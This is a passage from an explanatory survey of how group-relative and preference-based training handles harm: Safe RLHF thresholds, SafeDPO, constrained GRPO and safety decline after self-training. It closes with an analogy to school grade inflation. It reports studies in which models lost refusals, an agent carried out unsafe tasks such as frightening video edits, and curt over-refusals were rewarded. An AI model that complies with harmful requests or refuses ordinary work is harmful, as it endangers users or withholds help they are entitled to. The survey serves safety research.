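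### Whether collapse is inevitable

The claim by He and colleagues that eventual collapse is inevitable is too strong if collapse means losing accuracy across all problems at once. Their tuning experiments show that the usual settings only delay collapse on a large set of problems, but their runs on small sets didn't collapse, and neither did the masked runs of Ye and colleagues within ten passes. In Ding's model, whether collapse happens depends on the number of problems, the starting confidence and the strength of the coupling, all of which a developer can influence. However, nobody has shown that a large run can continue indefinitely.

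Convergence on one answer per problem is harder to avoid, since it also happens in small sets. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) prevented it by adding a bonus for rare answers. The bonus is c times the negative logarithm of the share of the group that gave the same answer. If seven of eight samples agree, each of them earns 1 + c ln(8/7) and the odd one out earns c ln 8, which is higher once c exceeds 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. In runs on 128 MATH-500 problems, the bonus prevented convergence at c = 0.6 but not at c = 0.45.

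| | Untrained | Majority vote | With bonus, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 is right | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a separate reward model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved correct answers that voting would have removed, but it eliminated nearly all the gain in single-answer accuracy. When a separate model chose among 32 answers, the untrained policy did best. Hwang and Hwang selected the problems so that half the initial majorities were wrong, which puts voting at a disadvantage.

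They also prove that, for a single problem treated in isolation, no bonus that treats all answers alike can change which answer is most likely. Such a bonus can keep a correct minority answer available, but promoting it over a wrong majority takes information that favours the correct answer. Votes from other models can provide some of that information. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), fine-tuning on solutions that agreed with other models raised MATH-500 accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 for solutions that agreed with the policy's own majority and 5.5 for solutions with correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, however, the two kinds of agreement did about equally well. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the vote only to propose an answer, which a verifier then has to confirm.

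## Why safety needs a threshold as well as a ranking

Enough samples may include the right answer to a mathematics problem, but every answer the policy gives to a harmful request may be harmful. Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick elderly people into revealing their bank details, and all four sampled answers comply. One contains the email and a script for a follow-up call, two contain only the email, and the last gives an outline with a warning that fraud is illegal. A grader scores their harm as 9, 7, 7 and 5 out of 10, and the reward is minus the score. The group average is −7, so the advantages are −2, 0, 0 and +2. Training therefore makes the outline more likely, even though a fraudster could use it.

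As with the failing group in the earlier sections, training still moves the policy toward the best answer it sometimes gives, which here would be a refusal. If the policy refuses one time in 50, 92% of groups of four contain no refusal, but the other 8% will eventually move it toward refusing. If it never refuses, training will settle on the least harmful way of complying.

Developers can't reward harmlessness alone, though, because a model that refused everything would then get a perfect score. They also reward helpfulness, but ranking answers by the combined reward then fails. Suppose the reward is helpfulness minus ν times harm, a refusal scores 0 on both, and the developer accepts harm up to 4. The fraud email has a helpfulness of 10 and a harm of 9, so it loses to a refusal only if ν is above 1.11. A brief answer about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix has a helpfulness of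 2 and a harm of 3, so it beats a refusal only if ν is below 0.67. No fixed ν gets both prompts right, but a rule that excludes every answer with harm above 4 and then picks the most helpful one does.

### Pairs in which both answers are unsafe

A preference pair always has a chosen answer, even if both answers explain how to commit fraud. DPO then trains the model to favour the chosen answer over the other, and nothing in the pair trains it to refuse.

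Such pairs arise easily from the way developers collect safety data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies out of a model and picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn. The less harmful answer could still be unsafe. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of that dataset, points out that harmful model outputs are included in preference data for safety training on purpose.

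One fix is to label answers as safe or unsafe in addition to ranking them. SafeDPO, as *Suan* (2026) describes it, reverses a pair's ranking if the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. It also adds a safety margin to the DPO loss. According to *BSO* (2026), this margin affects only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Discarding a pair avoids rewarding the less harmful of two unsafe answers, but it loses the information that both were bad. The model can learn to refuse that request only if someone supplies a safe answer to it.

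Ranking by harm also goes wrong when both answers are safe, because a curt refusal can rank above a careful, useful reply. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) criticises existing safety pairs for reinforcing refusals that are unnatural for the model. When a prompt has no unsafe answers, its method picks the rejected answer from the unhelpful ones. The threshold determines when to switch from ranking by harm to ranking by usefulness.

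### Safe RLHF and the meaning of zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave harm its own scale with a meaningful zero. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared the answers in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model R learned from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. A separate cost model C learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the labels together, by minimising the average of

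−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l))

Here y_w is the more harmful answer, y_l is the less harmful one, s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the costs. The other two terms set the absolute level of the costs. If both answers are unsafe, costs of 3 and 1 give the same first term as costs of −1 and −3, about 0.13, but the label terms add 0.36 in the first case and 4.36 in the second. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. The model therefore predicts that a crowdworker is equally likely to call an answer with a cost of zero safe or unsafe.

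Ideally, training would maximise the average of R subject to C ≤ 0 for every answer the policy might give to any prompt. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard for reinforcement learning and used an average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

With d = 0, the expected cost must be at or below zero, and a positive d demands a margin. They turned this into a single objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

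minimise over the policy, and maximise over λ: −average R + λ(average C + d)

Training alternates between updating the policy and adjusting λ, the weight on C. PPO updates the policy to raise R and lower C. Then λ rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B for three rounds, with new answers and new human labels in each round. The share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. The improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model.

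Comparisons within the first round are more informative, although GPT-4 judged them. Training on a single overall preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Using the output of a safe/unsafe classifier as the cost, with no ranking of answers, also improved harmlessness much less. In this experiment, then, combining a threshold with a ranking improved harmlessness more than using either alone. Even so, the cost model put about 15% of test answers on the wrong side of the threshold in the second and third rounds.

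### What a limit on the average allows

If ninety answers have a cost of −2 and ten have a cost of +5, the average is −1.3, which satisfies the constraint even though the ten are almost certainly unsafe. The average also runs over prompts, so adding harmless prompts to the training mix can lower it without changing any answer to a harmful request.

The multiplier doesn't solve the problem of the fraud email and the cleaning products either, because at any moment it is one number for all prompts. In theory, a fixed weight equal to its final value would lead to the same policy. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and all did worse than the adjustable one. That may mean adjustment during training helps, or that the right weight lay between those they tried.

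Work since 2025 has tightened the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit, then checks the result in a separate safety test. This guards against a sample of answers that happens to look safe, but not against errors in the cost model's scores. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare disasters by constraining the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the trained policy may exceed that level no more often than a reference policy does. The ten bad answers in the example would break this rule if the reference policy gave only two such answers in a hundred, but would pass if it gave ten. The rule is stricter, but it replaces the fixed limit of zero with a standard that again depends on another model.

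Other work changes how developers apply the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to multimodal models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the weights frozen and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

### The threshold under group-relative training

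The limit in such a constraint is a constant, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group average. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), the limit therefore acts only through the multiplier. If violations across the batch exceed the permitted rate, the multiplier rises and harm counts for more in every group.

Girgis and colleagues show that it matters whether rewards are normalised before or after they are added. Suppose helpfulness and cost have equal weights, but their standard deviations within a group are 2 and 0.5. If the algorithm adds them before normalising, helpfulness has four times the influence of cost, and changing one weight also rescales everything else. Normalising each separately before adding them avoids this. In a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, this kept the policy closer to its limits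 without hurting performance. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same approach for robot control.

It wouldn't help with the fraud email, however. Girgis and colleagues count each violation as 1 and everything else as 0, so the limit is an easily understood rate, such as 1% of answers. But if all four answers violate the rule, their costs are equal and every cost advantage is zero. That leaves only the helpfulness advantages, which favour the most useful fraud email. Raising the multiplier weakens this effect but can't reverse it. Graded costs would at least favour the least harmful answer, and a baseline that can't fall below a pass mark, as in CoRPO, would discourage all four.

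### Safety after self-training

Models can also become less safe while training on something unrelated to harm. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems before and after self-training. In Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding problems and solves them, and its reward depends on the result of running the code in Python. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that four such models handled safely, and the percentage of malware requests that the two coding models refused.

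| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malware refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 rates fell. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, but SALAD-Bench has over 21,000, and its declines are far too large to be noise. Shao, Ren and colleagues tracked HarmBench during 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. The HEx-PHI figures use a lenient threshold. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe, although an answer graded 4 already contains explicitly prohibited content under the written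 scale.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks matched to its current ability, completed 39.5% of a set of unsafe tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. Some of that rise may reflect greater skill, since its success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. But it also became more willing to carry out unsafe requests. After training, it edited a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, which it had previously refused to do.

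### What caused the decline

Absolute Zero's reward depended only on the code, so no choice of baseline could have protected the model's refusals. Shao, Ren and colleagues found nothing harmful in the training data, only ordinary coding tasks.

Shao, Ren and colleagues then replaced the reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions from the same process. The 7B coding model's safe rate had fallen from 70.5% to 63.5% with reinforcement learning, but it fell to 52.25% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning imitates correct solutions without comparing answers, yet it lowered the safe rate by more than twice as much. The researchers suspect that optimisation pressure is a root cause. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't report how much each method changed the model. The result does agree with earlier research they cite, in which fine-tuning on harmless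 data weakened safety.

Safety also fell without any training. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of malware requests, but only 54.4% when its prompt included strategies it had distilled from its own earlier coding work.

In another system, an automatic search for better coding performance produced a procedure that writes three answers and selects one. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Ranking the answers without a threshold probably caused the drop, since the selection step sometimes chose a more detailed and more harmful program. If the three answers were independent and any compliant answer beat a refusal, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%. The close match may be partly luck, because the three answers should often agree at the low sampling temperature used.

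Some of the damage can be repaired. DPO on 1,000 pairs of safety data raised the 7B base model's HarmBench rate from 59.5% to 62.75%. The original rate was 64.0%, so the remaining gap is five requests out of 400, though Shao, Ren and colleagues call the recovery incomplete.

### Restoring safety in a reasoning model

In November 2026, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, attempted a fuller repair on VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. Claude Opus 4.8 graded each answer to a harmful request from 1 (no harmful help) to 5 (full compliance), and graded the visible reasoning in the same way. The reward was

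0.75 × (5 − answer grade)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − reasoning grade)/4

For harmless requests, the reward rose with helpfulness, so the model couldn't maximize its reward by refusing everything. The training prompts included a safety instruction that the test prompts lacked.

Their method, ESPG, makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scores each on ten prompts, and shifts the weights toward the alterations that scored above average. It also pulls the weights back toward those of the released model. The table compares ESPG with a version without that pull, and with GRPO using the same reward and eight answers per prompt.

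| | Training prompts | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | none | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Altered copies, no pull | 30 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 30 | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The two versions with altered copies differ only in the pull toward the released weights, and that pull lowered the unsafe rate by 3.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). GRPO did much worse with fewer prompts, with an unsafe rate of 21.3% after training on 30 prompts, 23.7% on 50, 19.5% on 100, 17.4% on 500 and 16.6% on 800. Even with 1,000 prompts, its unsafe rate was only about as low as the released model's.

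Latif and colleagues blame groups in which all eight answers get equal rewards, which can easily happen when the safety instruction leads the model to refuse every time. With 30 prompts, each one comes up about 80 times in training, so more and more prompts stop contributing and the few that remain dominate the updates. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't record how many groups had equal rewards, and missing updates alone would have left the unsafe rate near 15%.

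Dividing by the standard deviation may have added to the problem, since it magnifies small differences, as it does in contests. If all eight answers are refusals but one gets a grade of 2 for its reasoning, that answer's advantage is about −2.6, the same as if it had fully complied with the harmful request.

ESPG is also a form of relative grading, because it scores each altered copy against the average copy. Those scores cover several prompts and seldom tie, so ESPG still gets a training signal when individual prompts no longer provide one. But the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate this advantage. ESPG generated 90,000 answers in training and GRPO 19,200, each method had only one training run, and the same Opus model graded answers in both training and testing. In one of two smaller tests with a single answer per prompt, GRPO produced the safest of the four models.

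### How much of the decline comes from relative grading

Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. After reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, the rate was 10.3% when the goal was following instructions, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. The rate rose only for general tasks, which suggests that comparing answers does not erode safety by itself.

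Training on preference pairs looks worse. In the two main branches of OLMo 3, the DPO stage raised the unsafe rate from 3.0% to 5.3% in one and from 8.9% to 12.2% in the other. We would expect this if some pairs rewarded the less harmful of two harmful responses, but the stage also introduced new data, and nobody has separated the two effects.

No experiment discussed here changed the baseline while keeping the reward, data and amount of training the same, so none measures how much of the decline relative grading caused. In systems like Absolute Zero, it probably caused little, because fine-tuning without any comparisons did more damage there and, for a fixed reward, subtracting the group average doesn't change the direction of the expected update. The larger cause is that the reward didn't account for harm. Relative grading does make the loss harder to notice and repair, because once every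 sampled answer to a harmful request complies, the advantages look the same as they would for a group of safe answers.

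## What school examinations show about ranking, criteria and grade inflation

A class ranking, like a set of advantages, shows only how members of a group compare with each other. Examiners have argued about this limitation for more than sixty years. In several cases, an outside test or a sudden rule change shows what their grades were measuring.

### From ranking to criterion-referenced grading

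During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and compared each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees. This suited the military, which wanted the best candidates for a limited number of places. In the 1950s he took up programmed instruction, in which writers revise step-by-step lessons until nearly every student succeeds. Ranking these students was of little use because almost all of them had near-perfect scores. So in 1963 Glaser proposed comparing a score with a clearly described skill or body of knowledge, which he called criterion-referenced measurement. W. James Popham, who helped to spread the idea, tells this history in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014).

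In Popham's example, a class spends a year on 250 hard words and then takes a spelling test on a sample of them. A pupil who gets 90% right has probably mastered about 90% of the list. The same score could put the pupil at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the comparison group did. Popham insists that the test itself is neither norm-referenced nor criterion-referenced, since one score supports both interpretations. GRPO with an answer key also uses one score in both ways.

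Neither reading establishes that 90% is enough. According to *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976), Glaser used "criterion" for a scale of behaviour that gives scores a meaning. At about the same time, Robert Mager wanted every teaching objective to state a minimum acceptable performance. Popham and a colleague combined the two ideas in a 1969 paper, and many educators came to think that "criterion" meant the pass mark. Popham later conceded that the paper had left this unclear. Defining the scale and setting the pass mark are separate tasks, as they were in Safe RLHF, where comparisons ordered the answers by harm and safety labels set the zero point.

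### What a quota hides and what a criterion lets through

Suppose ten pupils take a test of 100 words and score 92, 88, 84, 80, 76, 72, 68, 64, 60 and 56. One school gives an A to the top 20% and another gives an A for a score of 85 or more, so both award two A's. The table shows three possible outcomes for the next year's class on an equally hard test.

| Next year | A's under the quota | A's under the criterion |
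|---|---|---|
| Every pupil spells six more words | 2 | 4 |
| Every pupil spells six fewer words | 2 | 1 |
| Scores stay the same, but the examiner lets the mark for an A slip to 79 | 2 | 4 |

Grading by quota hides both the improvement and the decline. Grading by criterion shows them, but it also lets the examiner double the number of A's without any pupil learning anything. Someone who sees only the grades can't tell the first row from the last. The raw scores would distinguish the two, provided the tests were equally hard.

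### Rising scores behind a constant average IQ

IQ tests are the best-known case of a constant average with a large change behind it. In simplified form,

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − mean of the norm group) / standard deviation of the norm group

An IQ score is GRPO's advantage multiplied by 15, with 100 added, except that the comparison group stays fixed until the publisher tests a new sample. Newton (2011), in *A level pass rates and the enduring myth of norm-referencing*, points out that an IQ result gives a person's position in a whole population, not among the people who took the test on the same day.

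If the norm group averages 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8, a raw score of 40 gives an IQ of 100. If the next norm group averages 44 with the same standard deviation, a raw score of 40 gives an IQ of 92.5, and it takes a raw score of 44 to get 100.

In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn compared the results of people who had taken both an older and a newer IQ test. They usually scored higher on the older one, because its norms came from an earlier generation that had answered fewer questions correctly. He estimated that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers have since found similar gains in many countries, and the rise is now called the Flynn effect. In some countries, including Norway, scores later fell. Whether scores rise or fall, publishers reset the average to 100 with each new norm group.

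The rise in IQ scores known as the Flynn effect was much larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, and Flynn himself doubted that general intelligence had risen as much as the scores. Old norms can show that test performance changed, but not what that performance represents.

### English A levels and the supposed quota

A levels, the exams many English pupils take at 18, are reputed to have once been graded by quota. In 1960 an official council suggested giving an A to about 10% of candidates and a pass to about 70%. The national pass rate then barely moved until the early 1980s. In 1996 another official body said that the proportions had been "effectively fixed" until 1987, when criterion-referencing replaced norm-referencing.

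Newton calls this a myth, and the results for individual subjects support him. In 1980 the Cambridge board passed 85% of its candidates in German and 68% in economics. In chemistry it passed 73%, while another board passed 44%. Between 1960 and 1986, Cambridge's pass rate rose from 74% to 89% in French and from 73% to 91% in Latin. A fixed quota for each examination could not have produced these figures.

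Newton calls the real method attainment-referencing, in which examiners rank candidates by overall attainment, then look for the level of work that earned each grade in earlier years. He argues that A levels were never criterion-referenced either. Written criteria work for a narrow skill such as adding single-digit numbers, but for something as broad as statistics they soon become rough impressions. The change in 1987 was technical. The band of marks for a C had been so narrow that a small error could turn a B into a D, so the boards began dividing the marks between the B and E boundaries into equal parts.

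The boards also used statistics, expecting similar groups of candidates to have similar pass rates. In 1951 one board said it would rely on this rule only when there were many hundreds of entries from a wide area and no reason to think the kind of candidate was changing. Newton treats the rule as a check on the examiners' judgement, not as the definition of the standard. The distinction is fair, but the check still pulls each year's results toward the previous year's, so it could hide a slow improvement in teaching much as a quota would.

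He also considers whether the boards had a national quota of passes, with stronger groups of candidates taking a larger share. He finds this unlikely, because the boards denied having a quota and there is no record of anyone deciding to end one. But nobody had compiled the data to test this, and he leaves open why pass rates began to rise in the 1980s.

### Whether pass marks are arbitrary

Glass accepted criterion-referenced tests but argued that every method of setting a pass mark on them is arbitrary or starts from an arbitrary premise. He cited a study in which the same eight judges used two methods to set a pass mark for a 180-question professional examination. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the options that a barely competent candidate could reject and assume the candidate guesses among the rest, so a question with three options left counts as one-third of a mark. In Ebel's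 method, they group the questions by relevance and difficulty and state how many in each group such a candidate should get right. Nedelsky's method gave a pass mark of 46% and Ebel's gave 69%. Glass estimated that 63% of candidates would pass under Nedelsky's method and 7% under Ebel's.

Those pass rates are hypothetical, since he assumed that the average candidate answers half the questions correctly. Part of the gap also comes from a known defect in Nedelsky's method. As Cizek (1996) explains in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, the method allows no probability between one half and certainty, which may be why it tends to give low pass marks. The study is therefore stronger evidence against mixing methods than against pass marks in general. Glass's main point still holds, because judges using either method must imagine a barely competent person, and nothing in the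 test defines who that is.

Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, summarises the replies. Popham answered that a pass mark can rest on judgement without being capricious. He and others added that if somebody has to pass or fail people anyway, a good test with an imperfect pass mark leads to better decisions than no test. Shepard accepts this only where the decision is unavoidable and the benefits outweigh the errors. Candidates just above and just below the line are almost indistinguishable, however carefully a panel draws it. Dorn, in *Cut scores and democracy*, objects that defending pass marks by their good effects excuses poor methods of setting them.

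The debate ended without agreement on a theory. Cizek reports that specialists increasingly gave up the search for a true pass mark. He defines standard setting as a panel properly following a rational set of rules, by analogy with due process in law. The zero in Safe RLHF is likewise not a true pass mark, since it rests on crowdworkers' judgements. The reply that such decisions are unavoidable is persuasive there, because a developer who releases a model has accepted some level of harm, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

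Glass preferred to judge changes in performance, counting a rise as good and a fall as bad even if nobody can say what level is sufficient. He admitted that someone must then decide how large a fall to tolerate. His proposal also requires a measure that keeps the same meaning from year to year, and the meaning of school grades often changes.

### American school grades and outside tests

On a scale where an A is worth 4, the average grade of American high school graduates rose from 2.68 in 1990 to 3.00 in 2009 and 3.11 in 2019, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *High School Graduates Earning More Credits and Better Grades Than in Past* (2022). The board sets policy for a national test given to samples of pupils. Between 2009 and 2019, mathematics scores on that test fell among graduates who had taken more demanding courses, and science scores didn't change significantly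 at any level of coursework. The board later reported that mathematics and reading scores for the final school year had dropped another 3 points by 2024. Even students with a perfect 4.0 in advanced science averaged barely within the test's "Proficient" range, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, a federal research agency.

College admission tests show a similar pattern. *High School Grade Inflation and Academically Discrepant College Readiness Indicators* (Sanchez, 2026) examined students who had both a recorded grade average and a score on the ACT, which is marked out of 36. Between 2013–14 and 2023–24, their average grade rose from 3.22 to 3.40, while their average ACT score fell from about 21.0 to 19.3.

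This evidence has two weaknesses. The number of students taking the ACT fell from 2.09 million in the class of 2017 to 1.39 million in the class of 2024, so the averages may compare different kinds of student. Sanchez also works for the company that makes the test, and The Hechinger Report observes that such findings may be self-serving. But in an earlier analysis by Sanchez, which The Hechinger Report describes, mathematics grades still rose from 3.02 in 2010 to 3.32 in 2022 after adjusting for student and school characteristics. Results from the national test, which isn't a commercial product, point in the same direction.

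More lenient grading is probably a large part of why grades have risen while test scores haven't. Other explanations cover only part of the pattern. Chalkbeat's *High school grades are up, but test scores aren’t. Why?* mentions falling dropout rates, which would bring weaker pupils into the tests but wouldn't raise anyone's grades. Teachers may also reward effort that tests miss, but Sanchez cites research in which students with high grades and low test scores earned first-year college grades closer to what their test scores suggested.

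Sanchez also calculates the share of students whose grades are more than one standard deviation above their test scores, after converting both to positions relative to other students. This share was about 28% by 2023–24, after he estimated the many missing grades. If he converted each year's grades separately, raising everyone's grades equally would not change the share. The measure could then detect uneven inflation but not uniform inflation, for the same reason that centred rewards can't show a shift common to the whole group.

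### Harvard's A grades

At Harvard College, A's made up less than a quarter of grades around 2005, according to Ryan (2025), *Harvard says it's been giving too many A grades to students*. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (Harvard FAS) reports that between 2010 and 2025 their share rose from a third to more than 60%, and the median grade average at graduation rose from 3.56 to 3.83. In October 2025 the dean of undergraduate education responded with a report, Claybaugh (2025), *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, arguing that grades were failing at their purpose and damaging academic culture.

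No outside test covers these students, so the rise alone can't rule out that they had improved. The drop after the report is more informative. The share of A's fell from 60.2% in the academic year 2024–25 to 53.4% that autumn, according to Fox News, citing the student newspaper. Comparing one term with a full year isn't ideal, but students can hardly have become that much weaker in a few months, so the graders probably changed. Not all of them did, though. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s*, gives the share of A's in philosophy courses as 30% in 2015–16, 62% in 2024–25 and 66% in the year of the report.

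In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted to cap A grades. From autumn 2027, most courses may give A's to no more than 20% of their students plus four (The Harvard Crimson, *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'*, 2026). That allows 6 A's in a class of 10 and 24 in a class of 100. Harvard College (2026) estimates that about 60% of courses already comply. The cap does not apply to A-minus, which is supposed to reflect full mastery, while an A is for exceptional work.

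The policy thus adds a ranking to a criterion. If most courses end up giving as many A's as the cap allows, the share of A's will no longer show whether attainment has risen or fallen. Instructors can also still be lenient in awarding A-minuses, which the policy doesn't cap. Rinard, who supported the cap while conceding its downsides, now has to design assessments that limit the number of A's but still give an A-minus to everyone whose work is excellent.

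The Harvard Crimson editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) objects that a common standard is different from a common distribution. In a course such as Mathematics 55, which attracts only very well-prepared students, the cap makes outstanding people compete for a fixed number of A's. The same problem arises in the earlier group of answers scoring 9, 8, 8 and 7, where the 7 counts as a failure. Yet the cap has also led some teachers to grade by criteria. The Crimson reports that performing arts courses are replacing grades based on "vibes" with more concrete measures of performance, though some may drop letter grades altogether.

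### England's teacher-assessed grades

England provides a sharper test because its grading method changed abruptly. When the government cancelled examinations in 2020 because of the pandemic, schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the examinations regulator, first combined the rankings with each school's past results, which in effect gave most schools a quota of grades. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. After protests, pupils received the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. In 2021, teachers decided the grades themselves from pupils' work.

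The table gives official figures for England, rounded to whole percentages. GCSEs are the examinations pupils take at 16, and a grade 7 corresponds to the old grade A.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A levels graded A or A* | 25% | 38% | 44% | 36% | 27% | 28% |
| GCSEs graded 7 or above | 21% | 26% | 29% | 26% | 22% | 22% |

Higher attainment can't plausibly explain a rise of 13 percentage points in a year when schools closed for months. The fall afterwards doesn't measure attainment either. When examinations returned in 2022, Ofqual chose to set grades about midway between those of 2019 and 2021, and it went back to roughly the old standard in 2023.

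Teachers could have caused the rise without deliberately lowering their standards, through decisions that can each seem reasonable for the pupil. Suppose ten pupils each have a 60% chance of an A in an examination. About six will get one, because some will have a bad day. A teacher who gives every pupil their most likely grade will award ten. If another ten pupils each have a 40% chance, about four would get an A in the examination, but the teacher will award none, so the two errors cancel. If the teacher gives the second ten the benefit of the doubt, all twenty get an A, when only about ten would have got one in the examination.

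### How examination bodies hold a standard

One method, called equating, is to compare papers from different years by repeating some questions. Suppose last year's candidates averaged 60 marks and this year's average 60 on a new paper. Both papers include the same 20 questions, on which the average rose from 12 to 14. If, in earlier data, each extra mark on the common questions goes with four more on the whole paper, this year's candidates would have scored about 68 on the old paper. The new paper was about 8 marks harder, so a pass mark of 50 should drop to 42.

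The calculation assumes that the common questions are still as hard as they were. If the average rose only because the questions had leaked, the two papers were equally difficult and the pass mark should have stayed at 50. Equating would then lower the standard by 8 marks while appearing to preserve it. A change in the syllabus can cause a similar error in either direction. Replacing the common questions a few at a time limits leaks, but each round of equating adds some error, and small errors in the same direction accumulate.

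England mainly relies on a method called comparable outcomes, which predicts a group's results from its earlier ones. Newton described its basis in 2011, when boards routinely used GCSE grades to form expectations for A levels. For GCSEs the predictions come from tests at the end of primary school. Suppose that in a reference year 60% of pupils with high earlier scores and 10% of those with low ones got a top grade. If each kind made up half the candidates, 35% got it overall. When the share of high scorers rises to 60%, the prediction becomes

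0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

and examiners set the boundary so that about 40% get the grade, unless the scripts give them a strong reason to depart from it. This protects the first pupils to take a new syllabus, who tend to do worse because their teachers don't know it yet.

But if better teaching would have brought 48% of these pupils up to the old standard, about 40% still get the grade. The method adjusts for candidates' earlier results but assumes that schools add as much as they did in the reference year. It can also carry over drift in the earlier test's standard. If primary school results rise without any gain in knowledge, so that another tenth of pupils count as high scorers, the prediction wrongly rises from 35% to 40%. The A-level candidates of 2022 and 2023 had received inflated GCSE grades from their teachers during the pandemic, so an unadjusted prediction would have inflated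 their A-level grades too. Pupils who took GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 had no primary test results because the government had cancelled the tests.

England introduced the National Reference Test in 2017 to detect changes in performance that comparable outcomes would hide. Each year, several thousand pupils in a sample of schools take a short test in English or mathematics a few months before their GCSEs. Most of the questions stay the same and are kept secret, and pupils receive no individual results. If performance rises or falls, Ofqual can let the share of good GCSE grades move with it. The test didn't run in 2021, when grades were most generous, but the 2022 results showed no improvement over 2020.

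This test is a good outside measure because its questions are kept secret and reused, but it can drift too. Pupils have no personal stake in the result, so a change in effort could look like a change in attainment. Questions can leak or stop matching what schools teach, and the schools that agree to take part may become less typical. Sampling also limits what the test can detect. With 6,000 pupils sampled independently each year and a true pass rate of 70%, the difference between two years has a 95% margin of about 1.6 points. The real margin is larger because pupils come from the same schools. A decline of half a point a year would therefore take at least four years to stand out. Ofqual also matched the 2017 test to the GCSE grades pupils received that summer, so the test can measure change relative to the 2017 standard but not whether that standard was high enough.

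### What carries over to training, and what doesn't

A contest reward works like a quota because its average is fixed. If there is an answer key, a developer can still plot the raw rewards, as researchers can with the raw scores behind IQ. Some developers use stored answers as opponents. These resemble a fixed norm group, and replacing them, like replacing a norm group, means that earlier and later scores can no longer be compared.

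A self-judge's rising scores look like grade inflation, and a test that plays no part in the grading exposes both. The causes can differ, however. Pan and colleagues' essay judge became more generous, which is close to lenient marking. In Zhou's experiment the wrong answers became more convincing, which is more like pupils learning what pleases the examiner.

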